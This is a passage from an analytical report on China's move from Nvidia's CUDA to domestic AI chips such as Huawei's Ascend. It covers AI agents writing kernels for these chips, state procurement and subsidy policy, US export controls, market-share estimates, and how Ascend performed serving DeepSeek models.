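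The Muon task shows what the guidance contained. Muon is a method for training models that repeatedly multiplies a wide matrix (4,096 by 11,008 in one test) by a smaller square one. Written directly, its five steps need ten multiplications involving the wide matrix. The expert design needs only four, because it combines several steps into one square matrix and applies that to the wide one just twice. An agent that misses this idea can spend days tuning its tiles and still end up slower than the expert design.

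### Ascend kernels

Ascend C is much harder for language models to write. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) extended this kind of test to Huawei's chips and Google's TPUs. Wen and colleagues report that leading models got fewer than 5% of the Ascend C kernels right when they wrote them directly. Pan and colleagues cite later measurements in which the success rate was at most 2.1% for Ascend C, compared with 44–53% for CUDA. The most likely reason is that models train on public code that contains a great deal of CUDA and very little Ascend C.

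Wen and colleagues' AscendCraft, from January 2026, gets around this in two stages. First, the model writes the kernel in a small language resembling Triton. The program specifies how to divide the work among the cores and how large the tiles are, and marks each step as copying in, computing or copying out. It omits details such as the padding for data that doesn't fit the 32-byte rule. Human experts supply examples for each category of operator. For softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities, the example goes through the row's tiles three times, first to find the largest number, then to add up the exponentials, and finally to divide by the total.

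In the second stage, the model translates this program into Ascend C in up to four steps: the part that runs on the host computer, the kernel's set-up, the computation and, where needed, the padding. Each step has its own translation rules and examples. AscendCraft compiles the code after each step and sends any errors back to the model before continuing.

On 52 tasks, 98.1% of the kernels compiled, 90.4% gave correct results, and 46.2% ran at least as fast as PyTorch's eager mode on an Ascend 910B2. All five kernels for optimizers, which adjust a model's parameters during training, matched or beat eager mode, largely because they fused several operators. All five kernels for reductions, such as sums, were correct, but none reached 80% of eager mode's speed. The tasks left out matrix multiplication and convolution, which need the cube cores. Wen and colleagues don't name the language model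 they used, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from their method.

AscendCraft also generated two kernels for mHC, a way of connecting a model's layers that DeepSeek had just proposed. Both were correct on the first attempt and ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as eager mode. An experienced developer working with a language model then raised these speedups to 15.9 and 7.2 times within a day.

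Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticCANN*, measured how much the lack of training data matters. They used DeepSeek's V4 models, which produced no correct kernel for anything beyond simple number-by-number functions unless they received help. On layer normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's numbers, the success rate rose as they added information to the prompt:

| Information supplied | Correct kernels |
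|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| How Ascend's pipelines and memory work | 40% |
| The above, plus limits on buffers and alignment | 60% |
| The above, plus worked examples | 80% |
| The full guide, with different parts for each stage | 90% |

The initial prompt was only about 800 tokens long, so a good short manual can replace much of the missing training data for known kinds of operator. It helped less with harder operators. 56% of attempts at a fused kernel succeeded, but no attempts succeeded at a kernel that adds a small array to every row of a larger one.

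The strongest results come from Huawei. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) consists of 53 operators for AI systems to write, including matrix multiplication and several kinds of attention. Each operator has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, and the hidden cases should prevent tricks like the ReLU kernel. In October 2026, Pan and colleagues' agent system, CANNBot-CAKE, passed every public case and 98.28% of the hidden ones on the Ascend 950PR. Its kernels were on average 1.33 times as fast as the baseline. The system chooses among four ways of generating code based on how each has done on similar operators, and it records lessons in a shared wiki that later runs consult.

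CANNBot-CAKE averaged 78.6 points out of 100 overall but 63.3 on the hidden cases of the eight hardest operators. In Gao and colleagues' scoring, a kernel that is always right and exactly as fast as the baseline earns 75, so the kernels for those eight operators were probably slower than the baseline. Pan and colleagues took the best of several attempts for each operator and don't name the models the system uses, and Huawei built both the agent and the test.

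This work doesn't require Nvidia chips or American models. In *From Experience to Expertise* (2026), the agent tested its kernels on Ascend 910Cs, and the language models that wrote them also ran on Ascend.

### The same agent on other Chinese chips

Moore Threads' and Hygon's GPUs work more like Nvidia's, so they should be easier targets. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Beijing academy that leads FlagOS, tested agents on writing the same 110 PyTorch operators in Triton for six kinds of chip. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 92% right on Nvidia's A100, 93% on Moore Threads, 88% on Hygon and 83% on chips from Iluvatar, a Shanghai company.

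To reach those results on the five other platforms, the agent used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens as on Nvidia and took 1.7 to 2 times as long. The gap was larger for weaker set-ups. AutoKernel, an agent built to tune kernels, fell from 87% correct on Nvidia to 25% on Iluvatar when it used the Chinese model GLM-5.0.

A correct kernel is still cheap. Claude Code used about 1.5 million tokens per correct kernel on Nvidia, averaged over a larger set of 210 operators. The whole study used over 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, so at its average price per token, each of those kernels cost roughly $2. For the most expensive agent, the figure was about $8 per kernel.

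### Whole programs

In January 2026 a developer reported online that Claude Code had moved a program's CUDA code to AMD's ROCm within an hour. This is believable, since the hipify tool already does much of the conversion by renaming CUDA calls. The agent also found and fixed what the renaming broke, which used to take a programmer. But this was a single program, and a port that runs isn't necessarily fast. The report is also weak evidence about the Ascend 910, whose kernels need a different structure.

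The largest port of this kind did not involve AI chips. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to port Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript on servers, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun's developers had written most of its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the old and new versions. An AI lab moving its code to another chip can similarly check the port by comparing the outputs of the two versions.

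The comparison fails on speed. Sumner, like Google with its migration agent, could leave most of the optimization to the compiler, but a faithful translation of a CUDA kernel may be slow. Chen and colleagues' Ascend port was far slower than the Nvidia original even after an agent had tuned it.

### What still goes wrong

An AI agent can write a kernel that compiles and runs but is slightly wrong. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) calls such kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips near misses, and describes an agent that repairs them instead of rewriting them from scratch. The typical causes of near misses are rounding errors that build up when a kernel adds many 16-bit numbers, mistakes at the edges of tiles, and misuse of Huawei's functions.

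A test for these errors needs a limit on how much difference to allow. Gao and colleagues compute a reference result in 64-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor and measure each number's relative error against it. For 16-bit floating-point results, the average error must be below about 0.1% and the largest below about 1%, with separate rules for numbers close to zero. At least half of each operator's public test cases have sizes that don't line up with the blocks the chip handles most efficiently. This test doesn't need an Nvidia chip, but it covers only one operator at a time.

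CANNBot-CAKE failed only 73 of the 4,240 hidden cases, but those failures were spread over 15 of the 53 operators. A company that tested a kernel on 20 ordinary inputs could easily miss a fault that appears in one of every 80 inputs.

Agents also struggle to make correct kernels fast, especially where experts have already optimised the code. In Zang and colleagues' test, Claude Code got 94% of the cuBLAS routines right, but its versions averaged about half the speed of Nvidia's. Pan and colleagues' agent worked on a kernel for Engram, a DeepSeek design for which the benchmark had no official optimised kernel. After 20 rounds and 1,037 calls to a language model, the kernel ran in 47% less time. It still took on average 12.6 times the theoretical minimum, although real kernels are unlikely to get very close to that minimum.

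That kernel also failed 12 of its 20 official tests at first, even though it had worked during development. The test machine used a 910C with 40 vector cores instead of the 48 on the development chip, and the kernel's two programs divided the on-chip memory differently on that machine. The agent fixed this in the last round. Companies therefore need to retest kernels when they move from one Huawei chip to another.

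Faults in a chip maker's compiler or driver are harder to fix, since an agent that can't read the source code can only work around them. On Moore Threads' chips, Triton's compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On Iluvatar's, missing features affected at least 10 of the 110 operators, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. More capable models won't remove these obstacles entirely, though a chip maker can fix each one for everybody. Huawei's decision to open-source CANN should help agents as well as human programmers.

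Even a fast and correct kernel may do little to speed up the model that uses it. *KForge* (2026), which describes a system that writes kernels for four accelerators, notes that testing kernels individually does not show how they affect a complete model. A serving engine may already fuse the same operators or choose a different kernel.

### How far cheaper ports change the decision

In the earlier hypothetical example, a company broke even if it spent $7.5 million a year on chips. If agents removed 80% of its switching cost, it would break even at $1.5 million a year. Some switching cost would remain because people would still have to check results, retrain staff and fix what agents can't.

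Agent-written kernels might also be slower. If they cut the rival chip's delivered performance from 75% of Nvidia's to 65%, the break-even would be $3.9 million, still well below the original figure. AI help therefore matters most to small and medium-sized companies whose rival chips already perform reasonably well.

### Does Nvidia gain as much?

Nvidia can use the same agents, and they write CUDA more reliably than Ascend C. Its engineers, who know its chips best, can work with them, while outside developers use them to bring more programs to CUDA. *LLM-Based Porting of Optimized C++ to CUDA Through Deoptimization and Reoptimization* (Mukunoki, Mikasa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two openly available models could port 12 scientific programs tuned for Arm processors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced at least one working CUDA version of each program. The other model, from Alibaba,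 failed all 50 attempts on two of them in the single-pass test. Removing the Arm-specific tuning before porting made the CUDA versions faster in five of 18 comparisons and slower in three. Code tuned for one chip can therefore be harder to port well to another, which is also a problem for anyone moving CUDA kernels to Ascend.

If both sides' kernels improved by the same percentage, the rival's relative performance would not change, but the follower usually has more room to improve. Suppose Nvidia's kernels reach 80% of what its chip can do and the rival's reach 50%, and agents close half of each gap. Nvidia's performance would rise by an eighth, to 90%, and the rival's by half, to 75%. The rival's relative performance would then improve by a third, from 0.75 to 1.0 in the earlier example. Agents can also find algorithms that need less arithmetic, which is how some of their Muon kernels beat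 the theoretical minimum time for the original PyTorch computation. Nvidia could benefit from such discoveries first, but the mathematics works on any chip.

The follower also has a working example to copy. It can check its results against the original program's on any input, and it knows what speed to aim for. In Li and colleagues' test, guidance raised the five models' average performance score by 34%, which gives a rough idea of how much an expert's design helps. Rivals can get similar guidance by studying open Nvidia kernels such as FlashAttention. Advice on the algorithm should carry over to Ascend, while advice on GPU threads would help only with GPU-like chips. cuBLAS is closed, so outsiders can measure it but can't read its code.

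This advantage is smaller on the day a new model comes out. The model's PyTorch code can serve as a correct reference for everyone, but fast kernels usually exist only for the chip the laboratory used to develop the model. Agents could still shorten the wait for fast kernels on other chips. AMD's engineers needed 26 days to make DeepSeek V4 Pro run well, and an agent working around the clock might do much of that work in a few days, though nobody has yet shown this on Ascend for a whole model of that size.

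China's gain also depends on which models its engineers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer theirs in China, although Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, evidently had access for their test. Without guidance, the two Chinese models in that test reached about half the experts' speed, while GPT-6 Astra exceeded the experts' speed. Chinese models already write many ordinary operators correctly, and with a good manual they can do so for Ascend. Chinese chip makers will probably need human experts for longer than Nvidia will to write the few kernels that determine a large model's speed.

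## What has the Chinese state done, and what has it bought?

Many Chinese companies have to leave CUDA whether or not AI agents make switching easy, because Beijing discourages them from buying Nvidia's chips and Washington limits which ones they can buy. Together, the two governments moved much of the Chinese market to domestic chips in under four years. Very little of Beijing's funding for the shift went directly into software.

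### Keeping Nvidia's chips out

Beijing has done much of this through unpublished instructions. In 2025 officials discouraged big technology companies from buying Nvidia's advanced chips, citing security concerns, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Companies also need official approval to import the Nvidia chips that American rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Neither report cites a published law.

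These instructions largely cancelled out an American concession. On 8 December 2025 Washington approved exports to China of the H200, a GPU one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It had blocked the weaker H20 earlier that year, and Chinese officials had responded by pressing companies to switch to domestic chips. Companies with American permission to buy the H200 received none at first. Nvidia later shipped small batches, which brought in less than 1% of its data centre revenue, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

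Beijing can tighten or relax an unpublished instruction at any time. That is useful in trade talks, but it gives companies a reason to wait before committing to a new platform.

### Public money and approved chips

In late 2025 regulators ordered new data centres that had received any state money to use only domestic AI chips, two people told Reuters. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and regulators would decide case by case on those further along. The sources did not say which agency gave the order or whether it applied nationwide. The order could affect many projects, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, and AI projects alone have drawn more than $100 billion in state money since 2021. At least one project in the north-west that planned to use Nvidia chips stopped before construction began.

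The state's building plans would extend the same preference. Constantin (2026) reported a draft five-year, $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres using 80% domestic technology (*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, expects about 4 trillion yuan (roughly $600 billion) of new investment in computing networks by 2030, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). That is about twice the draft plan's figure, so the two presumably cover different things. The NDRC also said the first cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips was in use.

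Approved-supplier lists have clearer legal force. In December 2025 the industry ministry added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to the procurement list of Xinchuang, the programme that replaces foreign technology in public offices. The list goes to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*.

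On 26 May 2026 two state testing centres published security certificates for nine AI chips from seven makers. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) lists the makers as Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar, MetaX and Moore Threads. The certificates last three years and in practice serve as a catalogue for public buyers. Cambricon's absence doesn't mean its chips failed, because makers choose whether to submit them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*.

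The certificates cover security and reliability, so a buyer learns little from them about how well a PyTorch program will run. Huawei's certified chips are the Ascend 310 and 910. The May list does not include the 950 generation, the first that can run kernels written in CUDA's style. A public body that bought only from the list would therefore have to rewrite its custom CUDA kernels in a different style.

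### Subsidies, funds and alliances

Some local governments make domestic chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used them. Huawei's chips may need two to four times as much energy as Nvidia's, so half-price power would offset the difference only at the low end of that range.

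Other local support is less clearly tied to the make of chip. 张 and 徐 (2026) describe subsidies for computing and electricity in Jiujiang, along with a 2 billion yuan industry fund. Shanghai offers vouchers for rented computing power, the use of AI models and the purchase of data. The rules in 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) require the supplier to be an unrelated company, but the description of what qualifies does not mention the make of chip, so the vouchers help AI companies without necessarily helping Huawei.

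The national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, invests mainly in manufacturing and raised 344 billion yuan for its third phase in 2024. In May 2026 IT之家 relayed a report that the fund would lead DeepSeek's first funding round, at a valuation of $45 billion. If it does, it will own part of a company that writes some of the best open kernels for Ascend, which may be the closest it has come to paying for software.

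The state also urges model developers and chip makers to work together. On 22 May 2026 NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said, in a statement published by IT之家, that the agency was guiding developers to do more to adapt their models to domestic chips. In July the agency called for cooperation across models, chips, cloud services and applications, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026). Neither statement mentions money or penalties. Companies have also formed their own alliances, such as the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance, which Huawei, Biren, Enflame and Moore Threads joined in July 2025 alongside model developers such as StepFun.

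| Measure | Date | Legal force | What it affects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to import Nvidia chips | In force by 2026 | Known from press reports | Demand |
| Domestic chips only in state-funded data centres | Late 2025 | Unpublished guidance | Demand |
| Xinchuang list | December 2025 | Procurement list | Public-sector demand |
| Security certificates | May 2026 | Published; used for procurement | Public-sector demand |
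| Cheap electricity and computing vouchers | 2025–2026 | Local programmes | Running costs |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | State investment | Chip supply |
| Guidance to adapt models to domestic chips | May 2026 | Public statement | Software |

Most of the measures increase demand for Chinese chips. Few fund shared software ports, although these would cost the state far less than subsidising every chip sold. Concentrating on demand makes some sense because chip sales also fund factories and Huawei's work on CANN. But the other makers' software budgets also depend on sales, and most of them sell far fewer chips than Huawei.

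### What Washington withholds

American controls on advanced chips for China began in October 2022, and Washington has since tightened and occasionally loosened them. Chinese companies responded by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell line, which Washington bars Nvidia from selling to Chinese companies (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Huang disagreed with the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

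In early November Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, a company needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster (2026), *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

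The rule measures that amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is 12 million:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

For Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is roughly 330 chips. It applies to the data centre, or to several linked ones, not to each customer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200, so that cluster would have been 2.7 times the limit. A small research project could still fit under it.

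Data centres that already provided more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

The first reported effects are delays to new models. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with its plans expect the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu (also called Z.AI) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it may now appear in early 2027 or later. Chips are only part of the reason, because American laboratories have also made it harder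 for others to train models on their models' answers, a technique called distillation.

Moonshot's expected delay is evidence that moving to Ascend is slow or expensive, since Moonshot could otherwise rent domestic chips and keep to its schedule. But the difficulty may come from a shortage of Ascend chips as much as from CANN, and the report doesn't separate the two causes.

### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

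Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. In the first half of 2026 it had 34%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000.

The 44% fall in Nvidia's shipments implies a drop of more than 500,000 chips, from about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 270,000, about half that amount. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

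Other estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia or foreign suppliers | Huawei or Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2022 | Nvidia 95% | Not given |
| Nvidia | November 2025 | Nvidia zero | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | Nvidia about 40% | Huawei about the same |
| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | Nvidia about 8% | Huawei about 50% |
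| TrendForce, forecast | 2026 | All foreign suppliers 21% | Chip makers 56%, internet companies' own chips 23% |
| IDC, units | First half of 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28% |

*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026) reports the Bernstein figures, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend had passed Nvidia in Chinese sales, though he admitted that good statistics are hard to find. IDC still had Nvidia ahead in June. The two may differ because Xu was counting revenue, later months, or only official sales.

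Nvidia's own figure of zero and IDC's 34% look contradictory. Licensed H200s can't account for much of the difference, because they brought in less than 1% of a quarter's data centre revenue. That is at most about $1 billion, or some 40,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. IDC's count of 678,000 presumably includes weaker models that Nvidia could sell legally and chips that reached China unofficially. In late 2025 Reuters found that B200s and H200s were still widely available on the grey market. But according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300.

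Unit counts don't measure computing power. Even if all of Huawei's 572,000 chips were 910Cs, with a TPP of about 12,000 each, the comparison with Nvidia's total would still depend on which models its 678,000 chips were.

| If all of Nvidia's chips were | TPP per chip | Nvidia's total, relative to Huawei's |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 0.24 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1.6 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 3.6 |

The real mixture lies somewhere between these extremes, so the same shipment figures are compatible with Huawei far ahead or far behind.

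Epoch AI's worldwide data, cited by Bruegel, allow a rough estimate of Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped in China. Nvidia makes half of the world's installed chips, and these provide up to two thirds of the computing capacity, so its average chip is up to twice as powerful as everyone else's. If Nvidia's chips shipped in China were also twice as powerful as the rest, its 34% of units would provide (34 × 2) / (34 × 2 + 66) ≈ 51% of the computing power. That is probably too high for legal sales, since the H20 is a deliberately weakened chip, but it could be too low if many of the other Nvidia chips were Blackwells.

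Market-share figures for China also leave out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and by late November the hourly rental price of a B300 had fallen 7% in under a month, according to The Business Times. Other factors may have affected the price, but this suggests Chinese demand for rented Nvidia chips was substantial. Chinese companies have therefore switched away from Nvidia less than data centres inside China have.

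### What the fall proves about software

Nvidia lost its share where the two governments withheld its chips, so the fall can't show that users prefer CANN or no longer care about CUDA. It does show that they can manage without Nvidia's newest hardware. Chinese companies denied Nvidia's chips kept building AI services, so the software lead was not impossible to overcome. The NDRC says the country's AI computing power grew to 2.8 times its previous level in the year to June 2026.

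According to a report by The Information, relayed in TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026), DeepSeek could have released V4 several months earlier but spent the time rewriting parts of the model with Huawei and Cambricon. A few months is a long time to spend switching for a laboratory with some of the best kernel engineers in China, and market share figures would not reflect the delay.

Chinese companies seem to prefer Nvidia when they have a choice. They rented its chips abroad, and smugglers kept finding buyers in China. But Nvidia's chips are also faster, so this preference doesn't show how much CUDA matters on its own. A cleaner test would be to let Chinese companies buy H200s freely, which Beijing has not done. Analysts quoted by the Associated Press consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200, so buyers would be choosing between them mostly on software, price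 and supply.

People at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, say that software was always the main obstacle to Ascend but that this has changed in the past 18 months, according to ServerNews. They say new kinds of AI model led the leading laboratories to rethink their code and rely less on CUDA's special features. HiSilicon has an interest in this account because it sells the chips, but DeepSeek's switch to TileLang for most of V4's training operators fits it. The explanation applies to laboratories that write their own kernels, and much less to companies that switched chips because of Chinese procurement rules.

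### Too few Ascend chips

Xu says that Huawei can't make enough chips even for its Chinese customers. According to TrendForce, Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and raise total Ascend output to 1.6 million. It shipped 572,000 chips in the first half, or 36% of the 1.6 million, but the shipment and output figures may count different units, since each 910C contains two processor dies. JPMorgan expected larger shipments of domestic chips in the second half, according to ABS News Service's *China Localises AI Chips* (2026).

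The bottleneck is manufacturing. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, and American restrictions keep SMIC from buying the best equipment. SMIC's most advanced stable process is roughly equivalent to the 7-nanometre generation, which Taiwan's TSMC introduced in 2018, and too many of the resulting chips are faulty. The other certified Chinese chip companies also need SMIC's production lines, which ran at over 93% of capacity in 2025. SMIC is improving, however. The research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newer process and called it China's most advanced chip manufacturing so far, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). SMIC also uses a newer process to make the Ascend 950PR.

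The state's demand measures have less effect when chips are scarce, because factories can't make more and extra demand mainly raises the price. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before V4's release, and prices rose by about 20%. In the earlier invented example, a 20% increase would raise the price ratio from 0.6 to 0.72, p from 0.8 to 0.96, and the break-even from $7.5 million to $37.5 million a year. Subsidies would then only offset a price increase that the demand measures had helped to cause.

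The chip shortage also slows Huawei's software development. A few very large customers get most of the chips, and Huawei's engineers tune the software for those customers. Researchers and small companies, who would find unusual bugs and write unusual kernels, wait longer for machines. A shortage of test machines similarly held back AMD's software, even though its customers could buy Nvidia chips.

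### Eleven suppliers, many stacks

The 11 Chinese suppliers in IDC's data mostly have separate compilers, libraries and adapters. After Huawei, the largest in the first half of 2026 were T-Head with 7% of the market, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%.

Software is mostly a fixed cost, so small chip makers spend far more on it per chip. If a chip maker kept 400 engineers, as many as Nvidia put on DeepSeek-R1, at an invented cost of $300,000 each per year, it would spend $120 million a year. That would be about $105 per chip for Huawei, at its recent rate of about 1.1 million chips a year, and $1,000 per chip for Hygon, at about 120,000 a year.

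Among the smaller makers, Hygon and Moore Threads imitate AMD's or Nvidia's software, which saves them much of the work. T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to internet companies that run their chips in their own data centres, so they can concentrate on a few programs. TrendForce expects chips designed by internet companies to take 23% of the Chinese market in 2026. Other small makers rely partly on shared kernels from FlagOS.

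The division also makes more work for model developers. If ten laboratories each adapt a new model to 11 stacks, they need 110 ports, while supporting Nvidia alone would take ten. In practice they choose among the stacks, and a laboratory under pressure to support domestic chips will usually start with Huawei, which sells four times as many chips as its nearest Chinese rival. Users of the smaller makers' chips therefore wait longest for new models.

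The state has done little to reduce the number of software stacks. Its May certificates went to seven makers, and local governments have their own companies to support. Backing Huawei alone would avoid much duplicated work, but customers would have no alternative if CANN were poor. It also wouldn't increase chip production, since Huawei and most of its rivals depend on the same factories.

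## How well does the Ascend stack work in 2026?

Chinese laboratories that move off Nvidia's chips usually try Huawei's first, so China's effort depends heavily on the Ascend stack. It is much better at serving trained models than at training new ones. Serving needs fewer kernels, and when a chip fails, some users have to wait or ask again. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass, and thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks. Time, correctness, delivered performance and labour can therefore differ between serving and training.

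Huawei's customers use two generations of Ascend chips, the older 910 (mainly the 910B and 910C) and the newer 950. The 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR, meant for reading prompts, has 128 gigabytes of memory that it reads at 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT, meant for writing answers and for training, has 144 gigabytes and reads it at 4 terabytes per second.

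### Serving DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

The best early evidence on serving models comes from Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 Ascend 910 chips with links fast enough for any chip to read any other's memory directly. Zuo and colleagues used these links to give each expert in DeepSeek-R1 its own processor die. They compared their speeds per chip with others' published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. In the table, efficiency means tokens per second for each trillion operations per second of peak speed.

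| System | Reading prompts, tokens per second | Efficiency | Writing answers, tokens per second | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service, H800 | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek's own profile, H800 | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910 | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |

Huawei's chip was about 10% slower than the H100 at both jobs, although its peak speed is about a quarter lower. The paper's headline speed for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, is higher than the table's figure because it is a projection that assumes the work spreads perfectly evenly over the experts. The speeds for writing answers, including the SGLang figure, assume that the model accepts 70% of the tokens drafted by speculative decoding.

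The Ascend version's answers were about as good as those from DeepSeek's official service. It trailed by no more than 0.73 points on any of the 16 benchmarks, and it led by 2.1 points on one Chinese exam.

Individual kernels also ran close to the hardware's limit by then. *AMLA* (2025) describes an attention kernel for the Ascend 910 that reached 614 trillion operations per second, or 86.8% of the theoretical maximum. One of its techniques is to rescale partial results with integer additions instead of multiplications. This works because a computer stores a floating-point number partly as an exponent of two, and adding to that exponent multiplies the number by a power of two.

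The Ascend stack's weak point was the labour needed to tune models for it. Zuo's paper has 46 authors from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI cloud company, and they tuned one model. Their results show what Ascend chips could do with direct help from Huawei's engineers, which few customers had.

### DeepSeek V4 on its first day

When DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026, both Nvidia's and Huawei's stacks could run it from the first day. Only Nvidia's could do that for V3 and R1. Shan and colleagues call V4 the first major open model with first-class support on Ascend on release day, and report that DeepSeek served part of its own API on Huawei's chips from launch. AMD's chips could barely run V4 Pro that day.

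The zero delay is less impressive than it looks, because DeepSeek reportedly did months of porting before the release.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contains little about Ascend. It states that the company validated one technique, a fused kernel for the mixture-of-experts layers, on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Ordinary kernels send out the tokens for all the experts, then do all the calculations, then send back all the results. DeepSeek's kernel splits the experts into small waves, so that while the chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one.

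The report gives a speedup of 1.50 to 1.73 times over kernels that do these steps separately, and up to 1.96 times where users want very fast answers. It does not separate the results for the two platforms, so the speedup on Ascend remains unknown. DeepSeek open-sourced only the CUDA version at the time, and Ascend versions of its libraries followed in September.

The same report gives a rule for when communication stops being a problem. In V4 Pro, sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes, where h is the length of the model's internal vectors, and the expert's calculation takes 6hd operations, where d is the expert's width of 3,072. A chip can hide the communication behind the calculation if

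peak speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* gives the 950PR a peak of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a link bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second. That is 500 operations per byte of link bandwidth, far below the limit, so the links should not slow this step on Huawei's newer chips.

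DeepSeek still used CUDA as its reference for correctness. It matched TileLang's compiler rules to those of Nvidia's compilers so that a TileLang kernel could produce output bit-for-bit identical to that of a hand-written CUDA kernel. A lab that gave up Nvidia's chips entirely would need a different reference.

In June, Shan and colleagues examined a profile of V4 Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, on the Ascend 950DT. Huawei had arranged the work so that different parts of the chip ran at the same time. The expert that every token uses ran alongside the experts chosen for each token and added almost no time. A small general-purpose processor on the chip planned the sparse attention once per step, which avoided a slow trip back to the server's CPU. Shan and colleagues found that the software was working and well organised, but they did not compare its speed with Nvidia's.

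Huawei's own benchmark figures for V4 also need converting before that comparison is possible. They give the time for one decoding step, and speculative decoding may produce several tokens per step. In a hypothetical case where a step takes 20 milliseconds and produces 1.7 tokens on average, each user would get 85 tokens per second. Shan and colleagues think reporting the time per step is fairer than assuming an acceptance rate, because that rate depends on what users ask.

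### How fast the Ascend 950 is

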